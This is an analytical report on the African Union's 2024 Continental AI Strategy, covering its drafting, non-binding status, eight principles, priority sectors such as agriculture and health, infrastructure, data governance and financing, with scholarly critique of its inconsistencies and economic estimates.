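# The African Union's Continental AI Strategy: Principles and Focus Areas

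## What is the Continental AI Strategy, and what principles guide it?

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a plan for how African countries should develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) between 2025 and 2030. The African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from its 55 member states, adopted the strategy in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July 2024. The strategy treats AI mainly as a means of economic and social development and leaves most of the work to national governments.

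The strategy is meant to serve Agenda 2063, which the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, describes as a 50-year plan for harnessing Africa's comparative advantage. Agenda 2063 has seven aspirations: prosperity, continental integration, good governance and human rights, peace, a strong cultural identity, development driven by Africa's own people, and influence in the world. A table in the strategy pairs each aspiration with a contribution from AI. The entries for peace are AI-driven warfare and disinformation, while those for cultural identity include the protection of languages, folklore and religion.

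### From a ministers' request to adoption in Accra

In October 2019, the AU's committee of communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh and asked member states to form a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African stance, a continent-wide framework for building skills, and a think tank that would recommend joint projects. Egypt chaired the group, and the public heard little about it for some years.

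By May 2022, the AU's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, a small group of expert advisers with AUDA-NEPAD as its secretariat, had begun work on a separate continental strategy. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, traces both efforts and concludes that the panel's work either stalled or merged into the ministers' process. AUDA-NEPAD staff did join the task force that advised on the final text.

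The communications ministers approved a conceptual framework in November 2023. The Executive Council endorsed it and told the Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. In April 2024 the Commission held online consultations on AI's benefits, its risks and ethics, the capabilities Africa needs, and international cooperation, and it had a draft by May. More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June, and the ministers endorsed the strategy unanimously, according to Capital Ethiopia's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The strategy went to Accra five weeks later.

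UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, helped throughout the strategy's development. The acknowledgements in the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) credit UNESCO with "Technical and Financial support", while those in the July version credit it with technical support only.

The May draft also shows signs of haste. Its summary mentions sixteen policy recommendations, but it then lists fourteen action areas. By July both numbers were fifteen, because the drafters had given information integrity and media literacy a separate action area. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, call the process "rushed and opaque" and date most of the real work to the months between April and July 2024. The inconsistencies in the text support "rushed". "Opaque" seems a little harsh for a process that included open consultations, though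 four online sessions in one month is not much for 55 countries.

### What kind of document it is

The strategy is not a treaty or a law, so it creates no legal duties, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. It also needs no ratification, unlike the AU's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data. The AU adopted that treaty in 2014, but it entered into force only in June 2023 because states were slow to ratify it.

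The AU instead asks for "domestication". For a treaty, that word normally means passing national legislation. Here it is used more loosely to mean that member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the strategy by writing and implementing their own national AI strategies.

Yilma, who teaches law at Leeds, and Wodajo, of ETH Zurich, doubt that domestication was the main purpose. They think the AU wrote the strategy mainly to have a common position in talks at the United Nations. UN members were then negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. Its first draft came out that April, just as the AU's drafting sped up. At the Accra session, the chairperson of the AU Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, told ministers that the strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would "serve as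 advocacy instruments" in the negotiations. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the strategy "can hardly be taken as an AI governance instrument".

Faki's words are strong evidence, but they explain the hurry better than they explain the strategy's contents. The strategy has a five-year timetable and a review in 2027, neither of which would help in a negotiation that ended in September 2024, and its text never mentions the Global Digital Compact. The Executive Council's requests to member states, which Yilma and Wodajo report, are also mixed evidence. The Council asked governments to support the implementation of both the AI strategy and the African Digital Compact. It also asked their UN missions to argue for the Compact's recommendations, and governments to promote the AI strategy in global talks more generally.

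Later in the same paper, Yilma and Wodajo address this difficulty. They cite the passages on domestication, along with proposals for a regional ethics board, an advisory board and changes to national law, and find no coherent account of the strategy's purpose. It reads in some places as a template for national strategies and in others as the start of a regulatory system, and they find no clear path to legislation. That criticism is more convincing than the claim about advocacy. Any purpose the strategy had at the UN lapsed two months after adoption, and the advocacy seems to have achieved little for a distinctively African view. According to Yilma and Wodajo, the compact's main results on AI were a scientific panel and a global dialogue, with hardly any room for African "cultures, beliefs and values".

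In February 2025, AUDA-NEPAD published an AI roadmap for 2025–2030. The agency presents it as a "complementary resource" that turns the strategy's high-level policy into practical steps under five pillars: human capital, infrastructure and data, rules for development and deployment, partnerships and investment, and governance and monitoring. The two documents partly overlap, since the roadmap proposes an advisory council and a dashboard when the strategy already provides for an advisory board and a progress dashboard. One page refers to the roadmap as "this Continental Strategy", probably a leftover from the expert panel's earlier project.

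Such overlap is common in AU policy on AI. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), an analysis for Cambridge's Bennett School, examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. Apart from the strategy and a handful of directives, most were broader digital policies or communiqués, and Turobov found non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination in them. The tone changed over the period, from grand talk of AI as humanity's last invention in early texts to a working definition and named sectors in the 2024 strategy. Turobov's main finding is that the AU uses policy to try to attract electricity, connections and money, rather than waiting for them before it makes policy. That helps to explain why the AU has such an ambitious AI plan when, by its own figure, about 590 million people on the continent lack electricity. Turobov worries that the plan may drift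 away from anything that institutions can fund or enforce.

### Vision, mission and structure

The strategy's vision is a prosperous and integrated Africa in which "responsible, ethical and African-centric AI" drives inclusive growth and makes the continent a key player in the global AI landscape. The May draft's version opened with AI itself and did not mention global standing. The mission is to use AI for social and economic transformation and "cultural renaissance", to minimise its risks to African people and countries, and to speed up the growth of member states' own capabilities.

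The Continental AI Strategy repeatedly uses the terms "development-oriented" and "Africa-centric" without defining them, but their meaning is fairly clear from context. *Development-oriented* means that AI systems should be judged by how they contribute to the goals of Agenda 2063 and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This is why farming, health and education rank above aims such as building the most capable models. *Africa-centric* means that systems should fit African conditions and problems, and that Africans should build, study and pay for more of them. The term does not mean self-sufficiency, since the strategy also calls for foreign partners, data and money.

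Below the mission come broad focus areas and, under them, fifteen action areas. Matching the list of action areas to the chapters of the strategy gives this arrangement:

| Focus area | Action areas, with the strategy's numbering |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | 1. Regional and national governance systems and rules |
| Maximising benefits | 2. Public sector; 3. Priority sectors; 4. Private sector; 5. Start-ups |
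| Building capabilities | 6. Datasets and computing infrastructure; 7. Information integrity and media literacy; 8. Skills and talent; 9. Research and innovation |
| Minimising risks | 10. Ethical principles; 11. Technical standards for safety and security |
| Investment | 12. Public and private investment |
| Cooperation | 13. Regional coordination; 14. Participation in global AI governance; 15. Partnerships with the rest of the world |

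The table has six rows, but the foreword and executive summary refer to five focus areas. The summary includes governance among several concerns under the heading of risk. Section 2.4, which sets out the focus areas in full, lists governance as a sixth area, and it then gets the first chapter. The May draft, two months earlier, had the same mismatch. Outsiders have tended to repeat the shorter list. For example, the entry in the OECD's policy database, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), summarises the policy actions under the same five aims and covers governance separately.

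Whether governance belongs under risk or stands alone affects what its rules are for. Under risk, they exist to prevent harm, but if governance stands alone, they also exist to promote growth. The strategy's first objective includes both purposes, as it calls for governance that will "manage AI risks and promote its growth".

The tenth action area, on ethical principles, matches the strategy's chapters least well. No chapter has that title. The nearest one under risk covers gender equality, inclusion and diversity, and the commitment to write ethics guidelines suited to Africa is one of many actions listed in the governance chapter.

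### The eight principles

**Local First** requires AI in Africa to address African problems first, using African solutions. The examples are health care, food security, clean energy, climate change and water. Under this principle, developing local talent is also "paramount". It also calls for respect for cultural values and customs.

Under the **People-centred** principle, AI should promote inclusive growth, well-being and cultural renaissance. The principle repeats the opening of Local First almost word for word in its middle sentence, but adds a focus on rural and remote areas, which have their own needs related to farming, health care, drought and flood.

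These two principles can conflict despite their shared wording, and the strategy does not rank any principle above another. For example, a health ministry might have to choose between a foreign diagnostic tool that works well now and a weaker local one that would give African developers experience. The foreign tool would be better for patients' well-being, but the local one would do more to develop local talent.

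**Human Rights and Human Dignity** is the most clearly defined of the eight principles. AI systems must "always uphold" dignity and gender equality, and respect the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and related instruments. Institutions already interpret these texts, so a citizen or a court can ask whether an AI system breaches a particular right.

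**Peace and Prosperity** calls for AI that advances societies where everyone is safe and secure and people protect the natural environment. The principle is so broad that the sponsors of almost any project could claim to meet it. A data centre that brought jobs but drained a town's water supply would support prosperity while violating the call to protect the environment.

**Inclusion and Diversity** has the opposite problem. It forbids AI to discriminate on a long list of grounds, including sex, race, ethnic origin, pregnancy, economic status, age, disability, language, religion and political opinion, and it calls for AI to empower African women in particular. It makes no exception for differences in treatment that have a good reason. Taken literally, it would prohibit most credit scoring, which discriminates by economic status, and a government chatbot that works only in English or French,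 which discriminates by language. The ban on credit scoring is almost certainly not intended, but it is unclear whether the ban on such chatbots is.

**Ethics and Transparency** is the weakest principle. It is addressed to the strategy itself, which "should provide guidance" so that member states can embrace responsible AI, and it lists things to avoid: bias, wider inequality, the marginalisation of groups unready for AI, and the loss of culture and identity. Transparency appears only in the heading. In May the heading was "Ethics", and by July the drafters had added "Transparency" without changing the text beneath it. The measures for openness, such as public registers of AI systems, are in the governance chapter.

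The **Cooperation and Integration** principle commits the AU, its regional blocs and member states to work together on governance, so that African countries can "self-manage their data and AI" while data moves across borders under regulation. It leaves open how much control a country should give up for a shared pool of data.

Under **Skills Development, Public Awareness and Education**, formal and informal teaching should prepare people for a future with AI. This is more a programme of work than a principle, and it reappears as the eighth action area.

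The AU's eight principles differ from the usual international lists. The strategy's summary of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics lists ten principles, including privacy, accountability and human autonomy. None of these three is the heading of an AU principle, although privacy and accountability appear later among the governance actions. The AU instead includes local production, regional cooperation and education. Its list is a statement of development priorities with a human rights clause, and that clause would help a regulator more than the rest.

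### Is there an African ethics of AI here?

Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner who oversaw the strategy, said in an interview at its adoption that AI "must help us preserve our identity, preserve our languages and cultures" (DT Next, *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost Africa's advancement*). Many scholars want more than preservation, arguing that the main codes of AI ethics rest on Western ideas of the self-governing individual and ignore African thought, an exclusion they call "epistemic injustice". Their usual remedy is Ubuntu, an ethical idea summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people.

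Yilma looked for Ubuntu, or any other distinctly African framework, in the national strategies of Mauritius, Egypt, Ghana, Benin and Rwanda and in the continental texts, and found little. Mauritius calls for a code of ethics without saying what should be in it. Egypt later issued a charter whose five principles closely match those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ghana planned to review and distribute OECD and UNESCO guidance, and Rwanda promised practical guidelines with no sign of a Rwandan perspective. Only Benin came close, with a list of key concepts that includes people, the planet, peace and solidarity. Yilma takes this as an indirect echo of Ubuntu, but that is doubtful because people, planet, prosperity and peace are also key terms in the UN's 2030 development agenda. Yilma studied only the five countries that had published strategies in English, which left out Algeria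 and Senegal.

The word Ubuntu occurs twice in the AU strategy, once as an example in the table on Agenda 2063 and once in the tenth action area, which calls for ethical principles that respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". None of the eight principles mentions it. The strategy also defines Ubuntu poorly. Ubuntu is the idea that people become persons through their relations with others, but the AU's phrase ranks the group above the individual, which fits poorly with a principle that protects individual rights.

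Yilma emphasises the verb "respect", which suggests that AI should not harm African values but that nobody has to derive rules from them. The wording is weak evidence for this, because the same sentence also refers to respecting human rights, which do generate rules. But the drafting history supports Yilma's larger conclusion. The expert panel's white paper of early 2024 had a passage on "defining African AI ethics", and Yilma shows that the strategy dropped this aim. The May draft still had a focus area on "enshrining principles of AI ethics", which would draw on global frameworks and develop them to meet national and regional challenges. In July that became a focus area on minimising risks. Over the same two months the drafters added three foreign models to the governance chapter as examples of best practice: the EU's AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation. Yilma and Wodajo point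 out that Canada had not enacted its bill and that Britain had not formally introduced any such regulation.

The strategy has more substance on language and culture. The African Union warns that generative models in English threaten linguistic diversity, and that AI systems may appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge. It asks for investment in technology for African languages, including those with little digital text, and for policies that use AI to preserve heritage. A government could fund these commitments, and an auditor could check them. But they amount to a cultural policy, and a developer could not learn from them how an African ethics differs from the OECD's.

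Turobov reads the AU's record more generously, as a consistent rejection of imported ethics in favour of home-grown values. This reading is compatible with Yilma's, because Turobov reports what AU bodies have declared they want and Yilma reports what they have written down so far.

Ubuntu might not have filled the gap. Yilma argues that it is too general to guide system design, that its meaning has shifted over time, and that it is rooted in southern Africa. Some leading accounts of "African ethics" exclude the Arab north, which would be a problem for a union that includes Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. The drafters may have had good reason to mention ubuntu only in passing.

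Others see more promise. Nanjala Nyabola, whose essay Yilma and Wodajo introduce, criticises shallow uses of Ubuntu but thinks the AU strategy's ethical demands point in the right direction. Mujib Jimoh, in the same collection, proposes the African Charter as a foundation for fair AI. This looks more practical, since the Charter is African in origin, already binds the states that have ratified it, and is the only source of African norms that the eight principles cite by name. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the Charter, has been slow to take this approach. In a draft study on AI published in April 2025, it called for African values in the design of AI systems but, as Yilma notes, left it to African states and "stakeholders" to work out what those values are.

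## Where does it want AI used, and which sectors come first?

The African Union prioritises AI in farming, health care and education, followed by adaptation to climate change. These sectors belong to the focus area on maximising AI's benefits, which also covers public services, established businesses and start-ups.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, compared the AU strategy with those of thirteen African countries and found a strong emphasis on development in all of them. They class the AU's tone as "instrumental", meaning that it treats AI as a development tool that needs careful management. They label Ghana, Senegal, Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire "enthusiastic".

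### Public services

The AU wants governments to use AI in welfare payments, tax collection, policing, utilities and traffic management. The software could flag anomalies, help officials allocate resources and free staff for more important work. Translation and similar tools could open services to people who cannot read, have a disability or do not speak the official language. The AU also encourages governments to publish data that universities and companies need to build such tools.

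African governments have made little use of AI so far, while a European Commission database cited in the strategy lists 686 AI programmes in the EU's public sector. The AU therefore proposes small pilot projects in selected countries, with help from companies and development partners, followed by a rollout across the continent. A regional database would record what governments have tried. But the plan does not set a test that a pilot must pass before the rollout. It needs one, because a tool that works for one country's tax office may depend on records or internet connections that another country lacks.

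The AU also calls for "innovation-friendly procurement processes" without describing them. The phrase usually refers to rules that let governments try unproven products or buy from young companies. In the governance chapter, the AU separately calls for procurement standards that make public AI fair and inclusive. Governments could do both by approving pilots quickly and checking products more strictly before wider use, but the strategy doesn't connect the two. The passage on public services also doesn't mention any dangers, even in policing.

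Language matters here, for example in Kenya, where the eCitizen platform offers more than 22,000 government services mostly in English, often with Swahili only in the page headings. Amol and Wanzare (2026), in *AI for eGovernance*, spoke to fifteen users and two support staff about four of these services. One student went to a cyber café because the mobile loan forms were too long and complex, and others had similar experiences. Applicants sometimes lost their funding because of hurried data entry in crowded cafés. The seventeen participants were a convenience sample, so the study cannot establish how common these problems are, but it does show where translation, simpler text and speech tools might help.

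Kenya's AI strategy for 2025–2030 prioritizes improving public services through automation and calls for technology that works in Kenyan languages. Amol and Wanzare note that the strategy mirrors the AU's approach. They also warn that better software would leave some barriers in place, since the platforms are designed as if every user had a smartphone.

### Five lists of priority sectors

Five passages in the strategy list priority sectors, and no two of the lists match.

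| Sector | Summary, focus areas | Summary, third action area | Table on Agenda 2063 | Third objective | Chapter on priority sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, health, education | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the top three |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public services | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Peace and security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Culture | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
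| Natural resources | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regional trade, justice | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Public services have their own action area and objective, so the gaps for them are harmless, but other omissions matter more. Culture has no actions in the benefits chapter, although "cultural renaissance" is in the chapter's title. The measures for heritage and languages are in the risk chapter instead, as is peace and security. A forestry ministry could cite the third objective to show that natural resources are a priority, but it would find no actions for them. In practice, the priority sectors are the four with their own actions.

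The AU puts agriculture first because African economies are agrarian, and it includes health and education because Agenda 2063 and the Sustainable Development Goals highlight them. It includes climate because of wildfires in North Africa, drought in the Horn and the south, and cyclones on the coasts. These brief explanations give reasons to care about the sectors, but the AU does not compare how much AI could achieve in each.

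*Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025), a study for the African Development Bank, does make that comparison, though only in economic terms. It projects that agriculture would receive 20% of the gains from AI by 2035, wholesale and retail 14%, manufacturing 9%, finance 8% and health 7%. Education is not among the top five, but that is a poor reason to drop it, since better schooling takes longer than a decade to affect GDP. The more surprising omission is retail, which the study ranks second but the AU leaves out of its chapter on business.

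### What AI would do in the four sectors

**Agriculture.** African farmers already have some small-scale AI tools that diagnose crop diseases and pests, predict produce prices, give expert advice or improve access to financial services. The AU wants these tools to spread, and it sees further uses in soil monitoring, automated irrigation and weather forecasting with satellite data. It mainly recommends that countries exchange experience. It also wants to raise awareness of AI's risks in farming but does not name any. One obvious risk is that a smallholder could lose the season's crop because of a wrong diagnosis.

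**Health.** The health sector made extensive use of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic, and existing systems track cancer patients and distribute medical supplies. The AU expects AI to help analyse medical images, detect diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, and sort patients by urgency. It calls for new tools for infectious diseases, maternal and child health, and non-communicable diseases. It acknowledges that AI could compromise privacy and make patient care reliant on algorithms, and proposes addressing both risks by raising awareness and sharing experience. The health section does not require diagnostic tools to be tested before hospitals use them. Approval of AI as a medical device appears only in the governance chapter, as an example of a possible gap in national rules.

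**Education.** This is the most cautious of the four sections. It proposes tutoring systems that adapt to each pupil, early screening for dyslexia, translation of text into sign language, and help with marking and attendance. But the AU warns that AI must not threaten teachers' rights or weaken pupils' thinking and creativity. It asks governments to weigh the "forward-looking yet unproven values of AI for education" against urgent needs, such as the teacher shortage. It also wants countries to validate AI systems before schools adopt them. Oddly, the strategy sets a stricter test for a tutoring program than for one that reads chest scans.

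Kenya's national AI strategy, published in March 2025, commits the country to AI literacy throughout education, in line with the AU's request for AI competency frameworks for students and teachers. Adedeji, Tchakounté and Yusuff (2026), in *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum*, report that teachers' capacity matters most for success, and that a 2024 study found no AI in Kenya's teacher training. Kenya's commitment is so far only on paper, and Iluobe and Selvan caution that national AI strategies often promise more than governments can soon deliver.

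**Climate adaptation.** Weather, climate and water hazards affected more than 110 million Africans in 2022 and caused over $8.5 billion in damage, according to World Meteorological Organization figures cited in the strategy. AI can already help forecast weather, track cyclones and heat waves, and map deforestation from satellite images, but Africa has few such applications. The most concrete action proposed is to develop early warning systems for floods, droughts and storms. The African Union mentions risks in this section without naming them, but elsewhere it warns that AI uses a lot of electricity and that data centres need fresh water for cooling, which would be a serious problem in a drought.

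### Centres of excellence

For all four sectors, the strategy proposes that the AU designate a centre of excellence to do research and build a "knowledge base" of use cases, so that countries can learn from one another. "Designate" suggests that the AU would choose existing institutions, and the strategy also asks the AU Commission for an inventory of the continent's AI research centres. The timetable puts the designations in 2025 and 2026. The number of centres is unclear, since the recommendations call for one in each sector and the actions call for several.

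Such centres could be cheap and useful. For example, a health ministry considering a malaria tool could find out which countries had used it, on which patients and with what results. But this depends on people reporting their failures, and neither companies nor ministries have much reason to, so a catalogue of use cases could easily become a list of pilots that someone wanted to advertise.

The centres would also have no power to approve products or make governments act on their findings, and they could not supply the electricity, data or money that many projects need. The strategy gives them no budget and sets no numerical targets for any sector. They would be more valuable if they tested competing tools in several countries and published the results, which their task of conducting "analysis" allows but does not require.

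### Businesses and start-ups

For established businesses, the AU recommends matching AI to what each country already produces. It would survey the main industries in member states and hold forums for companies to meet AI developers. Countries with large garment or construction industries would look for AI tools for them, while service economies would start with finance or tourism. Drawing on a World Bank article, the strategy links robotic automation to machinery, metals and chemicals, and image recognition to food processing. It also suggests that African companies could find niches in computer vision, language processing and chip design.

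This makes sense as a way to find early customers, but it could work against the aim of creating jobs. Garment factories are valuable to poorer countries largely because they employ many people, and automation could reduce that employment. The strategy lists job displacement among AI's general risks but does not discuss it in the section on business. The AU also does not say what a country should do if AI replaces workers in its main industry.

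The strategy proposes giving start-ups funding, mentoring, business incubators, awards, and access to data through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under special rules. Its most ambitious proposal is to harmonise tax, intellectual property and market-access rules across countries. A start-up that sells software in ten countries may face ten sets of taxes and several systems for protecting its work. Common rules would let it spread its costs over a larger market, which matters especially for AI because systems are expensive to build but cheap to copy.

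Harmonisation is also the hardest of these proposals to carry out. Governments would have to change their own laws, but the strategy is non-binding and contains no model law or deadline for this. The benefits might also be uneven. The strategy counts more than 2,400 organisations working on AI in Africa, of which 726 are in South Africa and about two-thirds are in the top four countries. A single market would help companies in smaller countries find customers abroad but also expose them to stronger competitors.

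### The economic estimates

The economic case relies on two large estimates. For one, the strategy cites the consulting firm McKinsey as saying that generative AI could add $2.2–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. If Africa captured 5% of that, it would gain $110–220 billion a year. However, McKinsey's *Leading, not lagging* gives the range as $2.6–4.4 trillion, which would make Africa's share $130–220 billion. The strategy doesn't explain why it assumes 5%.

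The other estimate is wrong. The strategy credits the consulting firm PwC with a forecast that AI could add as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, and it equates this gain with 6% of African GDP. But it also puts the combined GDP of the African free-trade area, which covers all AU member states, at about $3.4 trillion. A gain of $1.5 trillion would be 44% of that, and 6% would be only about $204 billion.

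The footnote leads to PwC's *Sizing the prize*, a 2017 study that estimated AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. The study gives a gain of $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, for "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets" together, with no separate figure for Africa. A shorter version from PwC labels the same group "Rest of world". The strategy's 6% is probably this 5.6%, rounded up and applied to Africa alone.

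The $1.5 trillion figure seems to have a different origin. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's press release *UN forum unveils the wonders of artificial intelligence and other STIs* (2021) argued that Africa could gain that much by capturing 10% of a $15.7 trillion AI market. This treats PwC's estimate of extra GDP as the size of a market, and the 10% is another assumption. The strategy repeats the idea in its benefits chapter, which mentions "capturing just 10% of the global AI market".

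Both numbers circulated before the strategy was adopted. In April 2024, *Microsoft Believes AI Can Truly Inject $1.5 trillion into Africa's Economy* reported the $1.5 trillion alongside a Microsoft lawyer's claim that Africa could gain $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP (Oluka, 2024). The drafters, or a source they used, probably merged the two. The UN Economic Commission for Africa has since lent the error authority by also crediting the $1.5 trillion for Africa to PwC.

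Newer estimates still differ widely. ITWeb reports that PwC now expects AI to add up to 4.9 percentage points to Africa's GDP by 2035. The African Development Bank estimates a gain of up to $1 trillion by the same year, or nearly a third of the continent's current output. The two studies may not measure quite the same thing.

The AU is more careful elsewhere. Just before the McKinsey figures, it concedes that "evidence on the social and economic impact of AI on Africa is lacking". In the benefits chapter, it says that AI's effects on African employment and well-being "are not well understood" and assigns the proposed advisory board to support research into them.

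## What does it want Africa to build, and who is to pay?

The African Union wants its member states to build what AI systems depend on: reliable electricity, broadband, data centres, computing power, datasets, skilled people and research. These also depend on one another. For example, a university that wants to train a model on photographs of local crops needs thousands of them, staff who know how to use them, and fast processors, which need steady power. The AU expects African governments and companies to pay for most of this, but it also seeks money from foreign governments, companies and charities.

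### Electricity, data centres and compute

The first requirement is electricity. The African Union says power cuts are so common in most African countries that generators and backup batteries are often the main source of power, and it suggests exploring renewable energy. The next requirement is broadband, because researchers and customers reach data centres over a network. The strategy puts internet use in Africa at 40% in 2023, double the 2015 level, but gives a figure of half in a later chapter.

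Africa had about 97 of the world's 5,364 large data centres in 2023, or 1.8%, but at least 15% of the world's population. The AU says existing centres meet about a tenth of the continent's demand, but gives no source. The count of data centres does not account for their size, and neither figure measures *compute*, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. A data centre can store files and host websites without any graphics processors used for AI. The strategy reports only two facts about compute, that universities and research institutes in most African countries lack powerful machines and that just 30 countries have all the world's supercomputers.

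The proposed actions are far too limited to solve these problems. The AU calls for investment in compute and for "green" data centres, but the actions in this chapter are to study what infrastructure AI requires, hold forums and encourage investors. None of them would build a data centre, and none deals with electricity. This is partly because governments and companies, rather than the AU, build power lines and data centres. But the AU could have asked each government to set a target, as Kenya has. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) reports that Kenya aims to lay more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027 and is extending its network from the 47 counties to 1,450 sub-counties.

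Foreign partners have since supplied some of the missing compute. A hub that opened in Rome in June 2025 has given 130 African start-ups access to graphics processors on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and to Microsoft and Amazon cloud services, according to *Africa's AI Builders Go Global*, an announcement by the UN Development Programme. The start-ups can use this computing power without waiting for better electricity grids at home, but the machines are in Europe.

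Tech.africa's *Amini, Foxconn and Bull form Africa sovereign AI partnership* reports that in May 2026 the Nairobi start-up Amini joined the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and the computing company Bull to offer Africa modular AI equipment designed for local power conditions. Whitehead (2026), in *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*, reports that in October the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, signed a partnership whose stated priority is compute. Both agreements are too recent to judge by their results.

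### Opening data and protecting it

AI models learn by finding patterns in large collections of examples, so the AU wants more and better data collected in Africa. Most data held by African governments and companies is inaccessible, often because they lack the storage, money or procedures to share it, while "a handful of companies" have most of the data about Africans. The AU proposes national and regional data pools, as well as data markets, and gives climate as an example. A drought model trained on records from ten countries should work better than one trained on records from only one.

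The AU also wants stronger protection for personal data, and it reconciles the two aims mainly by separating personal from non-personal data. It wants governments to make non-personal data easier to share and to pass privacy laws covering the rest. This works well for rainfall records and maps but is harder for medical scans, which are most useful to developers when they come with the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. Those details also make the patient easier to identify. The chapter on data doesn't specify how much information a hospital must remove before a scan counts as non-personal.

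The AU relies on two older documents to settle such questions. Its 2022 Data Policy Framework offers governments common principles for collecting, managing and sharing data while respecting privacy, but it is only guidance. The Malabo Convention is legally binding, but only on the states that ratify it. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Akana and King'ori call the framework vital for balancing data access and protection. They think the convention has had limited influence, since only 15 of the AU's 55 members had ratified it when they wrote.

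A regional data pool could therefore include one country bound by a treaty and another with only non-binding guidance. The AU's answer is a third document, a "regional instrument" on data sharing and cross-border transfers that would be consistent with the other two. The strategy leaves open whether this instrument would be binding. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, argues for reading the strategy, the framework and the convention as parts of one system. That is fair, because the strategy contains few data rules of its own, but it also means that gaps in the convention are gaps in the strategy.

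The principle that African countries should manage their own data can also hinder research. The AU acknowledges that "data sovereignty regulations", along with limited bandwidth, make it hard for African researchers to use computers abroad. It tells governments to address data localisation (rules that keep data inside a country) without recommending for or against it. If every government required local storage, a regional data pool would be almost impossible, and smaller countries would have to build computing facilities they could otherwise share.

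Some pooling may happen outside the AU. The UN Economic Commission for Africa has been working with Google on a Regional Data Commons, which would give African institutions data ready for use in AI.

### Skills and research

The AU wants schools to teach pupils coding, data analysis and modelling as well as how to use computers. It proposes a model AI curriculum for basic and higher education. Universities would teach the technical and ethical sides of AI, and vocational colleges would teach how AI changes particular jobs. The AU also asks for courses for school dropouts and for unemployed young people who have finished their education.

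Workers would need to keep their skills up to date, and the AU singles out judges, journalists, members of parliament and diplomats for special training. This is sensible, since a judge may have to assess evidence from an AI system long before the country has an AI industry. For the wider public, the AU favours e-learning because it is cheap and reaches many people, though it would reach fewer in places without electricity or the internet.

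Since adopting the AI strategy, the AU has replaced some of the plans that the strategy builds on. The strategy cites a continental education plan for 2016–2025 and a science plan that ran to 2024. Capital Ethiopia's *The Continental Strategy Shifts focus to green and digital economy by 2034* (2026) reports that African leaders have launched successors for science, vocational training and education, which run to 2034 or 2035. These may matter more for schools than the AI strategy does, because education ministries will probably use them to plan teaching as a whole.

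The AU writes that Africa's investment in AI research is insignificant and that the continent "does not show up" in citations in leading journals or in patents. The strategy also reports that Africa's share of contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose from 0.3% in 2010 to about 2.3% in 2020. Both claims can be true, since GitHub hosts all kinds of software and writing code is much cheaper than training large models. Together they suggest that Africa is less short of programmers than of the money and equipment that research needs.

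The AU therefore wants to map gaps in African research, link centres of excellence, and help researchers obtain funding and testing facilities. It also wants governments to "attract and retain" AI specialists but does not propose salaries, grants or other terms that might persuade them to stay. The order of investment matters because a country that trains many machine-learning engineers before it has compute or research jobs for them may be training them for employers abroad. The AU is aware of this danger and mentions in another chapter that African experts who have moved abroad are at the centre of international discussions on AI.

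The AU identifies a lack of data as a barrier to speech recognition and other software for African languages. People must record, transcribe and digitise speech before developers can train this software. But the data chapter has no action on languages, so a ministry that used only that chapter to plan its spending could easily overlook them.

### African money and foreign money

The chapter on investment takes up less than a page. It says AI development should "primarily rely on" African governments and companies, to secure "sovereign AI capabilities". The strategy doesn't define the phrase, but it seems to mean that African countries should be able to run and direct important AI systems without depending on decisions made elsewhere. Some governments already fund AI institutes, university centres and start-ups, but financing from African companies "remains insignificant".

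The strategy cites forecasts that AI investment will reach $38.1 billion in China in 2027 and €22.4 billion in the European Union by 2025, but it gives no figure for Africa. To raise more investment, the AU wants governments to declare AI a national priority, assess their readiness for investment and create attractive conditions for investors. It would also publish a toolkit for governments and companies. In May 2025, participants in a meeting that the AU Commission held with Ethiopia's government and the Institute for Security Studies declared AI a strategic priority for the continent, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). This is weak evidence that governments will spend more, because a declaration costs nothing.

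The chapter on cooperation, by contrast, calls for financial and technical assistance from foreign governments, international institutions and global companies, on the grounds that companies often profit from data generated by African users. The AU also plans a financing strategy and a regional fund for responsible AI. The fund would draw on regional and international development funds, companies and philanthropists. National budgets are not among the listed sources, so the fund might contain little money from African taxpayers, even though the strategy aims for self-reliance.

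These passages do not strictly contradict each other, because "primarily" allows for some foreign money. But the strategy has no budget, no target for African spending and no planned size for the fund, so nobody can check whether African money is the larger share. The only quantity specified in its financing actions is two forums on "Financing Responsible AI for Africa" between 2025 and 2030.

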